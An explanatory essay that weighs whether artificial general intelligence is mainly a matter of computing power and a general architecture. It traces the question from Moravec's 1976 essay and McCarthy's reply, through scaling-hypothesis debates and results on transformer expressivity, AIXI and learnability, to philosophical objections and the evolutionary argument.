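# Whether artificial general intelligence is mainly a matter of computing power and a versatile architecture

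## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. One long-standing view of how to build it holds that intelligence, in an animal or a machine, comes mainly from a large amount of computation running in a structure flexible enough to serve many purposes. Supporters point to evolution, which produced intelligent animals without a designer, and to the history of AI, where they say faster computers have done more than cleverer programs. Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford University, set out this view in an essay in May 1976. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote a page of objections that same month. Researchers still disagree along roughly the same lines.

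### Terms

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. It is usually measured in FLOP, with one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's essay on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, puts the model's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, meaning that a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would have needed 3,640 days. At 86,400 seconds per day, that is about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine ten times faster would have finished in 364 days but performed the same number of FLOP. Older authors use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which is also a rate.

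An architecture is the fixed structure through which a system computes and learns. GPT-3's architecture is a transformer, a stack of near-identical layers that each weigh every piece of a text against the pieces before it. A brain's wiring plan is an architecture in the same sense. An architecture is versatile, or general, if it can learn many kinds of tasks without a redesign for each one.

The training method is the procedure by which the system learns. It includes the objective, which for GPT-3 was to predict the next word in text from the Internet; the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers after each error; and the division of compute between model size and data. With a fixed amount of compute, making the model larger means training it on less data.

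Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favor some conclusions before it has seen any data. For example, engineers can design an image-recognition network to treat a cat in the left corner of a photograph like a cat in the right corner. A network without that bias has to learn from examples that the two are equivalent, which takes additional data and compute.

### Three claims under one slogan

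"It is mostly compute" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

The possibility claim is that some computation, suitably organised, would be generally intelligent. It doesn't say when such a system will be built or what it would cost. A working AGI would prove the claim. Evidence that brains work by processes a computer could reproduce also supports it, but it would be refuted if someone showed that human thought depends on something no computation can supply. A few philosophers reject the claim. McCarthy (2007), in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, names John Searle, who thinks the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine is incoherent, and Hubert Dreyfus, who thinks AI is impossible.

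The bottleneck claim is that computing power, more than ideas, has been the main limit on progress in AI. The claim gains support if old methods that had failed began to work once computers became more powerful, or if the research areas with the biggest computers progressed faster than the rest. A problem that went unsolved for decades as computers got faster, and was then solved with a new idea, would count against it. The cleanest test would be to run today's methods on old hardware and old methods on today's hardware, and see which combination performs worse.

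The sufficiency claim is a forecast that more compute in an existing general architecture will reach AGI without further basic ideas. Steady improvement across all abilities, including the weakest, would support it. It would count against the forecast if an ability stayed poor as compute grew and improved only when someone added a new mechanism.

The sufficiency claim is hard to state precisely enough to test, though. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak hypothesis, that a model's error rate falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that experiments can refute the weak hypothesis but not the strong one, because the strong one doesn't predict exactly which abilities will appear or when. A proponent can therefore attribute any failure to too little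 compute. "Basic idea" is also vague, so a critic can call any improvement in training a basic idea after the fact. A test of the sufficiency claim has to specify the ability, the amount of compute and the permitted changes in advance.

The possibility claim is only that a suitable program exists among all the programs a computer could run. The sufficiency claim is that our present way of searching, given more power, will find it. One can consistently accept the first and reject the second, as McCarthy did for decades. He defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and expected human-level AI, meaning programs that solve problems and achieve goals as well as people do. But he reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when it would arrive.

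The bottleneck claim is similarly independent of both. Compute could have been the main limit for sixty years and stop being so next year. It is also possible that ideas were the main limit all along and that the transformer was the last one needed.

### Moravec's essay

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) complained that most plans for building AI lacked "an essential ingredient", processing power. He first pointed to octopuses and squid, which evolved large brains separately from vertebrates, an example of convergent evolution. He took this to suggest that intelligence is easier to construct than people assume. In a revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) spelled out his reasoning that if evolution has produced something, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly difficult.

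Moravec then used human vision to try to measure how far computers fell short. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million points. Nerve cells near the retina apply simple operations to such a picture, for example subtracting the local average brightness so that edges stand out. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one such operation, so he assumed it performed a thousand operations on each picture, one after another. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second.

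Moravec compared this with the PDP-10, the shared mainframe that most AI laboratories then used. One tightly hand-coded operation of the same kind took the PDP-10 at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 by 256 points. That is about a sixteenth of a million points, so a million-point picture would take 160 seconds. The computer therefore performed 1/160 of an operation per second, while the visual system performed 10,000, or 1.6 million times as many. Moravec reasoned that a clever program would not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture, so he divided this figure by ten and rounded the result to 100,000 PDP-10s.

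Most of the numbers in this chain are measurements or nearly so, but the thousand layers rest on Moravec's stated assumption that the cortex computes as densely as the retina through its whole depth. If the cortex works differently, the figure could be far off in either direction.

Moravec also compared the brain with the PDP-10 in a second way. If a brain has 40 billion neurons and each can switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, its state can change by up to 40 trillion bits per second. By a similar count, the PDP-10 reached at most about 10 million. The ratio is four million, which Moravec gave as "about a million". The agreement between the two estimates is less impressive than it looks, because the second treats every neuron as a simple switch used efficiently, but it still makes a small gap hard to believe.

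Moravec expected falling hardware prices to close the gap. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he expected microprocessors to speed this up to a hundredfold fall in five years, followed by a tenfold fall in the next five. A million dollars would then buy human-equivalent hardware by about 1986. He also sketched a machine with a versatile structure, in which thousands of ordinary processors would exchange messages through a switching network. The network could imitate any fixed wiring pattern and change the pattern from one moment to the next, so one part of the machine could process images while another reasoned abstractly about the scene. The flexibility was in the hardware, and people would still have to write the programs. The essay contains no general learning procedure of the kind that supporters of the sufficiency claim now have in mind.

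The best-known passage compares AI with powered flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Moravec wrote that flying was "heartbreakingly difficult" without a high enough power-to-weight ratio, and cited Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft. With enough power, he argued, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can then refine the aerodynamics by experimenting on mediocre aeroplanes. He thought AI researchers were trying to design the optimal aeroplane from first principles with no engine.

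This is a rather good argument about the order of work, but it does not show that computing power is sufficient. A shingle with an engine can fly, yet somebody still has to work out how to steer it. Moravec seems to have agreed, because he described the remaining problems as engineering ones that would yield to incremental improvements and "occasional insights into sub-problems". His essay defends the possibility claim and the bottleneck claim. Only one sentence, which McCarthy singled out for criticism, goes much further.

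### McCarthy's comments

The essay is dated 12 May 1976, and the file containing the reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976), is dated 29 May. McCarthy doubted Moravec's conclusions in general, for two reasons. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that the computers of the time, if programmed well enough, could already achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.

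In the billion-fold remark, McCarthy denies that more computing power is sufficient for AI, and in the remark about present computers he denies that it is necessary. Someone can hold either view without the other, and the evidence against each is different. McCarthy also conceded, though people tend to leave this out when they retell the quarrel, that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase. He was not against faster computers, but he thought they would not substitute for knowing what to compute.

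Moravec stated that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and merely too expensive to run, which McCarthy called "simply false." McCarthy tested the statement with Moravec's own figures. The full treatment of one picture takes a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, or 160,000 seconds (about 44 hours). Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model, the KL-10, would need only 32,000 seconds (about nine hours). A slow machine running the right program still gives the right answer, so if speed were the only thing missing, someone could have run the program on one photograph and had the result within two days. Nobody could show such a result, which meant the program did not yet exist.

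This looks like a decisive refutation of "we already know how". It is weaker against the bottleneck claim, because finding a program takes far more computation than running it once. At 44 hours a picture, a researcher testing one idea on a thousand pictures would wait five years. Moravec had already laid the basis for this answer in his essay, where he wrote that more power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment and use the results to find improvements. Memory was another obstacle, and waiting longer would not remove it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his work on stereoscopic vision had needed enormously more memory and speed.

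McCarthy also objected to the appeal to animals. He read Moravec as recommending networks of neurons because animals have them, though he allowed that he might have misread him. He replied that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Evolution's choices are therefore no guide to the best design. This objection doesn't weaken the possibility claim and, if anything, supports it, since engineers can use designs that evolution could not.

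In 2007 McCarthy still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to equal a person, this shows that its designers do not understand the mechanisms behind the task. This view of understanding is defensible, but a machine that reached human level through sheer compute would not count against it, since by McCarthy's reasoning it would only show how little its makers understood. Such a machine would still refute his doubt that current ideas plus more computing power could reach that level.

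### The estimate of 1998

Moravec's first hardware forecast was wrong, as no AI laboratory had a million-dollar brain equivalent in 1986. Two decades after making the forecast, Moravec (1998) explained in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that computing prices had fallen as expected, but funding for AI had fallen with them while the number of research groups grew. From 1960 to 1990, the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he rated as barely insect level. He called this the big freeze. After 1990 the power doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across country.

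Moravec's new estimate of the computing power needed to match human behaviour again started from the retina, this time comparing it with working robot-vision programs. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina makes about a million such detections for each image and handles ten images a second, so a program would need a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match it. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching human behaviour should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to have that much power in the 2020s, and home computers to have it before 2030.

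By Moravec's own account, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose from about 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The last tenfold increase came from scaling up by volume instead of by number of neurons. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the paper when it appeared, counted signals between groups of cortical cells and got 10¹⁶, and later estimates vary even more widely. Moravec offered the chess computer Deep Blue as a check. It beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check adds little support for the estimate because Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction.

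A larger difficulty is that Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second is a rate, comparable to FLOP/s. It is the speed needed to run a mind in real time, and does not give the total computation, in FLOP, needed to produce one. If we count one instruction as one FLOP, a machine at Moravec's human level would have taken about a hundred years to train GPT-3, which is not generally considered an AGI. Moravec partly anticipated this, since he expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the ones inside the robots, and then to copy the results. But his predicted dates are for the cheap machine that runs the mind.

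The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether faster hardware explained progress across AI. Progress had tracked hardware in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, but Hanson (1998), in *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought processor speed was the limit there. They had instead chosen fields where they thought the limit was how much their programs knew. If they were right, Moravec was generalising from the cases most favourable to him. Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and enormous stores of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether knowledge gathering would also keep pace with hardware.

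In his reply, Moravec wrote that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances, but that other bottlenecks would come to the fore if someone gave a few researchers 100 teraops overnight. A hundred teraops is 10¹⁴ operations per second, his own figure for the human brain, so he did not think that human-level hardware would immediately produce human-level AI. He thought that the missing ideas would come from trial and error by large numbers of people, and that the speed of their computers limited the speed of the trials.

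### The view since 2020

After GPT-3, the stronger claim gained a name and a following. Gwern judged that Moravec's forecasts for the 2020s were holding up and stated the scaling hypothesis, that intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a scale not yet within reach. This is close to the sufficiency claim defined above, and it includes a general way of learning, which was missing in 1976. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was still defending a version he had written down in 2017 as the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to Patel (2026), in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei lists seven things that matter, including raw compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at scale. In such statements "compute"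 is often shorthand for compute plus a good training method, and how much each contributes is an open question.

Albanie's *Reflections on 2025*, from December 2025, is the restatement that goes back most directly to Moravec. Albanie calls the view the "Compute Theory of Everything", with some irony, and describes himself as a convert. While working on computer vision at Oxford, he had spent months designing architectures with carefully chosen inductive biases. In early 2021, a simple system that used vastly more compute in its initial training made his approach obsolete. He reads Moravec's 1976 essay as the original statement of the pattern he had experienced, and Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) as the modern statement.

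Albanie's story is good evidence for the bottleneck claim in one field, where a simple rival beat methods with clever biases because of its scale. He then goes further, citing the size of the computing clusters now on order and Moravec's opening line of 1998, that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. He concludes that if Moravec is right, "we are not approaching a plateau". But he leaves out a condition Moravec attached to that line when Hanson pushed him, that hardware arrives gradually enough for people to find the ideas that go with it.

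## Could enough computation in a general structure be intelligent in principle?

Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about how to build an intelligent machine, but neither doubted that one could exist. The usual argument for that view starts with Alan Turing's 1936 proof that a simple device, the universal machine, can imitate any other computing machine when given a description of it. Every ordinary computer, including the PDP-10, is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory. The argument also depends on a premise about physics, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so if the principle is true, some program would respond to every situation as a given person would. A computer that ran this program fast enough would be as intelligent as that person, at least in its behaviour.

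This is good support for the possibility claim, although the premise is a conjecture about the world that mathematics alone cannot prove. It does not help with choosing an architecture or with the hard part, which is finding the program. If universality were enough, the first stored-program computers would have been as good a starting point for AI as any later machine with the same speed and memory.

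### What a network can represent and what it can learn

In 1989, George Cybenko and a group around Kurt Hornik separately proved that a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can match any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, to any accuracy, if the layer has enough units. A few units together can produce a bump that is high for a narrow range of inputs and close to zero elsewhere. Enough bumps of the right heights, placed side by side like the bars of a bar chart, will trace any curve.

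The number of bumps in the bar chart grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten may be enough for a function of one input, but a function of two inputs then needs a ten-by-ten grid of them, and a function of 100 inputs needs 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many functions need far fewer units than that, but the universal approximation theorem gives no way to tell which ones, or to find the right settings from examples.

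Cryptographic hash functions show that a network can be capable of computing a function without being able to learn it from examples. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) mentions them as a case that learners cannot handle. A hash function scrambles its input by a short, fixed procedure, which a network of moderate size could carry out exactly. But the outputs look random, and as far as anyone knows, a learner that has seen a million input-output pairs will do no better than guessing on the next one.

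### What a transformer can compute

A transformer is not computationally universal if it has to answer in a single pass. The pass goes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes every position in the text simultaneously. A longer text adds work within each layer but no layers, so the number of operations the transformer can do in sequence stays the same.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, if the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. The circuit may grow wider as the input grows, but only polynomially. If the transformer's numbers have a fixed number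 of digits, it can do even less, because majority gates are no longer available to it.

Some quite easy tasks probably lie outside TC⁰, such as following a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long series of swaps, or deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets. The proofs rest on standard conjectures, and nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

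The limit changes if the transformer may generate intermediate text before it answers, a practice called chain of thought. Each new piece of text, or token, joins the input for the next pass, so longer text allows more passes in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input length. If it grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains little and presumably still can't find a route on the map of one-way streets. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can follow the cups, and more generally imitate any machine with a fixed number of internal states. If it may grow as any polynomial of the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the tokens, Kolaitis and Sengupta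 report, it can simulate any Turing machine.

The proof uses the transformer's generated text as the memory of a Turing machine, which has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records one step, including what the head wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was in the same place, and retrieves the symbol written then.

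These results are about idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction assumes a simplified form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling numbers between layers, and they concede that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. More importantly, the mathematician chooses the weights in such proofs, so the proofs don't show that training would find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting the formal results to real trained models as a central challenge for the field.

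Still, the results bear on the claim that general intelligence is mostly a matter of compute. If the conjectures hold, a one-pass transformer can't follow the cups through arbitrarily many swaps, however wide its layers are. The same architecture can do it when the extra compute is used for more steps in sequence. So adding FLOP can't always replace arranging them differently, though the change needed in this case was small.

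### A short procedure that would suffice

With unlimited compute, we could find the right program simply by trying them all. Leonid Levin published a procedure for doing this in 1973, now called Levin search. It works for problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, since anyone can multiply the factors and compare. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, it runs all possible programs in parallel and gives a program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total time. It checks each answer and stops at the first correct one. If some program of l bits, even one nobody knows about, solves the problem in time t, including the check, Levin search solves it in at most 2ˡ × t.

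Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by 2ˡ. His algorithm searches proofs for programs that provably solve the problem, and runs the one with the best proven time limit. For any well-defined problem, it is at most about five times slower than the fastest such program, plus start-up time. However, the start-up time grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Hutter calls his bounds on it "tremendous". He also warns that the result doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and matching a person's abilities is a very poorly specified problem.

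Hutter defines intelligence as earning reward in an unknown environment. At every step, his theoretical agent, AIXI, considers all the programs that could have produced its observations so far. It gives each program a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits, so that simple explanations count most. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the programs. In his course *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter claims that such an agent has "essentially all aspects of rational intelligence".

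No computer can run AIXI. Its weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. According to Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, the main drawback of that weighting is that it is uncomputable and can only be approximated. Hutter therefore also defined a limited version, which considers only programs with a length of at most l and a running time of at most t. He proved it superior to any other agent within the same limits, but its own computing time is of the order of t × 2ˡ.

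If intelligence is defined as reward-seeking, this procedure is a very clear case for the possibility claim. It is short and general, has no built-in knowledge of any subject, and would work with enough computation. But the number of programs to test, 2ˡ, quickly becomes enormous. A commonly cited estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history is 10⁴¹ operations, or roughly 2¹³⁶. If testing a program took a single operation, that much computation would let blind enumeration cover programs of up to about 136 bits, which is 17 characters of text. If each test took a million operations, the limit would fall to 116 bits. A computer a million times more powerful would raise it by only 20 bits.

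The compute that trained GPT-3 would have been enough for blind enumeration of programs up to 78 bits long. The training produced a network with 175 billion adjustable numbers. Many other settings of those numbers would have worked just as well, so the search didn't have to get every digit right, but even a list of the hundred most common English words takes more than 78 bits. A program that acquires its knowledge from data could be shorter than one that contains it, but even a bare program for training a transformer runs to a few hundred lines, or tens of thousands of bits.

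Training gets much further than Levin search because the optimiser can calculate from each error which way to adjust every number in the network, whereas a failed program in Levin search provides no information about which program to try next. There are other ways to guide a search. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* presents a form of Levin search that reuses solutions to earlier tasks, and a system of this type learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

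Something similar applies to AIXI's weighing of every explanation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) note that exact probabilistic reasoning generally requires summing over an exponentially large number of alternative explanations. They propose training a neural network to approximate the sum, and argue that their design's answers would converge on the correct probabilities as compute increased. Such a system would be similar to AIXI but practical. But convergence in the limit is little guide to how much compute the system would need, which depends on how well the network's shortcuts suit the problem.

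### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose you have seen ten digits of a string of zeros and ones and have to guess the eleventh. Exactly half of the possible strings that begin with those ten digits continue with a 0. If every string is equally likely, no rule can beat a coin toss, whatever computer it runs on. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. It shows that every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

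Taken at face value, this would rule out a general learner. The usual reply is that real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Yet ordinary software shortens a page of English by half or more. Real data are therefore very untypical of all possible data, and a learner that prefers simple explanations will do well on many of them. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the inductive biases of neural networks match the structure that real data share.

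This reply seems right, and it implies that a "versatile" architecture is one whose inductive bias happens to suit most of the problems people care about. Even AIXI has an inductive bias, because it favors worlds that short programs can describe, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a bizarre world has a very short description, and an AIXI that used this language would assign that world a high prior probability.

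Defining AGI runs into the same difficulty. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that if tasks can be mixed in any proportion, the average score an agent is guaranteed to reach is its score on its worst task. People would fail a test based on that score too. Any claim that a system is an AGI therefore has to specify the tasks and how much each counts. The phrase "nearly all cognitive tasks" does so roughly, because the tasks are the ones people do.

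### A claimed proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

A much more ambitious argument also relies on worst cases. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that nobody can create human-like intelligence by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They accept the possibility claim, granting for the sake of argument that human thought is computation and therefore that a program with human-like behaviour exists. But they claim that finding this program is intractable, meaning that the resources needed become astronomical as the situations get more complex.

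They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and the ways humans behave in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance, and she doesn't have to succeed every time. Her probability of success and the program's advantage over chance only have to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, where n is the length of a situation's description in bits. If n = 1,000 and d = 2, for example, one in a million is enough for each.

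The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of examples that each pair a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether some efficient program below a given size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Van Rooij and colleagues cite 2022 work by Shuichi Hirahara that implies this problem is intractable, under the standard assumption that the hardest problems of this type have no fast solution.

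Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold; otherwise, the second would. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

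Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects to the step where the learner receives the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof requires it to work on any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Human behaviour is far more structured than such distributions need to be. For instance, a record of human chess moves has to follow the rules of chess.

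Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if sound, would also rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Its steps remain the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection for testing image recognition. Learning to label ImageNet would then be intractable, but a neural network had learned to do it by 2012. The same steps would even imply that no machine can learn to separate bright pictures from dark ones.

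One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones whose results nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps on the paper. Removing those steps makes the problem artificial, like asking a learner to predict messages encrypted with a secret key. He also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. His point about intermediate steps fits well with the results on transformers, where written steps also made otherwise unsolvable problems solvable.

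Guerzhoy's objection defeats the headline claim. There is also a practical reason to doubt it. The theorem would rule out even a slight advantage over chance as the situations grow, yet language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply to such examples that AI systems only look human-like until someone tests them rigorously. They may be right that the systems differ from people in important ways, but a system can differ in those ways and still do better than chance.

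The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that a short, efficient and perfect program can exist even if every fast method of finding it from examples fails. Inferring that enough training will find such a program because it exists therefore requires a reason specific to human behaviour and to the learner's biases. Nobody has proved that there is such a reason, and Guerzhoy says plainly that he has not proved the opposite of the claim he criticises. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that no one who calls AGI inevitable has a procedure with a proof that it will work. That is a fair criticism of the word "inevitable", but engineers have built many things without such a proof.

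### Objections from philosophy

In 1980, John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. The main reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and would still not understand a word. Whoever is right, the argument assumes that the answers are perfect, so it is not an objection to an AGI defined by what it can do. It therefore gives less reason to reject the possibility claim than McCarthy's summary of Searle suggests.

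Roger Penrose denies that a computer could match human behaviour, at least in mathematics. His argument, which builds on one by John Lucas, starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose holds that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so the mathematician cannot be following any such system. *Learning in brain and machine* reports the conclusion that the mind is not a formal logical system. The usual reply is that the mathematician can be sure of the statement only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and she could not know this about a system as complicated as a program equivalent to her own brain. Human reasoning may also be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem places no limit on inconsistent reasoners.

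Penrose's objection requires the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle to be false, and he has proposed that brains use some undiscovered, uncomputable physics. He also ties this physics to consciousness, so his objection covers both behaviour and experience. *A third transition in science?* (2023) reaches a similar position from biology. It argues that organisms keep finding new uses for things in their surroundings, and that no mathematics based on set theory can capture these uses. It concludes that organisms cannot be universal Turing machines and that general AI is ruled out. It adds that a formal proof of this claim is probably impossible, so readers must judge how plausible it is.

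Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also deny that machines could behave intelligently. They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and they reject both the universal approximation theorem and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle as answers. They add that intelligent behaviour requires models of open-ended environments, in which past averages are a poor guide to the future, and that such models are unachievable. But a machine can match a person at a task without predicting what that person would do, as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov. People also act in unpredictable environments with imperfect models, and AGI only has to do as well as they do.

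Hubert Dreyfus began attacking AI in the 1960s, when most programs worked by applying explicit rules to symbols. He argued that an experienced driver or chess player sees what to do without consulting rules, and relies on a body and on a background of everyday know-how that nobody could write down in full. This objection concerns intelligent behaviour, and it predicted well the trouble that rule-based programs ran into. The main reply is that it does not apply to systems that learn from examples, since nobody has to write down the know-how for them. Dreyfus partly accepted this, but in 1988 he and his brother Stuart raised the problem of generalisation: two networks can give the same answers on every example they have seen and different answers on the next one. They suggested that a network might need the size, architecture and initial wiring of a human brain to generalise as people do. Dreyfus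 was no longer arguing that a machine could not be intelligent, only that its inductive bias might have to be very close to ours.

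## Does the fact that evolution produced intelligence show that engineers can?

The human brain and its inductive bias came from random mutation and natural selection, which work without a plan. It seems to follow that engineers, who do plan, should be able to build something just as intelligent, and much faster. Moravec reasoned this way in the 1970s, and the argument still appeals to people. Its strength depends largely on a rarely stated premise about how lucky evolution was.

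### The premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers states the evolutionary argument with two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if it did, then we can produce AI before long. He concludes that there will be AI before long, unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops people from using their abilities. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries.

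The argument depends mainly on its second premise. One could deny it by saying that evolution needed an immensely complicated history that we could never reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, and he counts extraordinary luck as a kind of miracle. This makes the second premise much easier to accept, but the first now claims that evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck. Biology has established that evolution produced human intelligence, but the added claim about luck is a matter of probability, and we can't check it by rerunning history.

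Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two forms of the argument. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
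4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom grant the first and last premises. The third requires some optimism about engineers, and that optimism needs support from something other than evolution. But too much optimism makes the argument pointless, because someone who thinks AI researchers can solve even problems that are extremely hard for blind search doesn't need to ask how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence.

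The other form, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest with a claim about computing power. Genetic algorithms breed candidate solutions by mutation and selection. If computers will soon be fast enough to run as much selection as went into the human brain, we can expect similar results. This form depends mostly on the premise about computers, which Shulman and Bostrom doubt because a straightforward simulation would be out of reach even after another century of Moore's law. It also needs the second premise, because if evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a trillion, a faithful rerun of Earth's history will almost certainly fail.

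Something that evolved without a designer can still be hard to design, though people often treat the lack of a designer as evidence that design is easy. Mice also evolved without a designer, and no engineer is close to building one. Instead of a designer, evolution had an enormous number of trials. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. With that many trials, blind search may find things that a planner with a good theory and a few thousand trials would miss.

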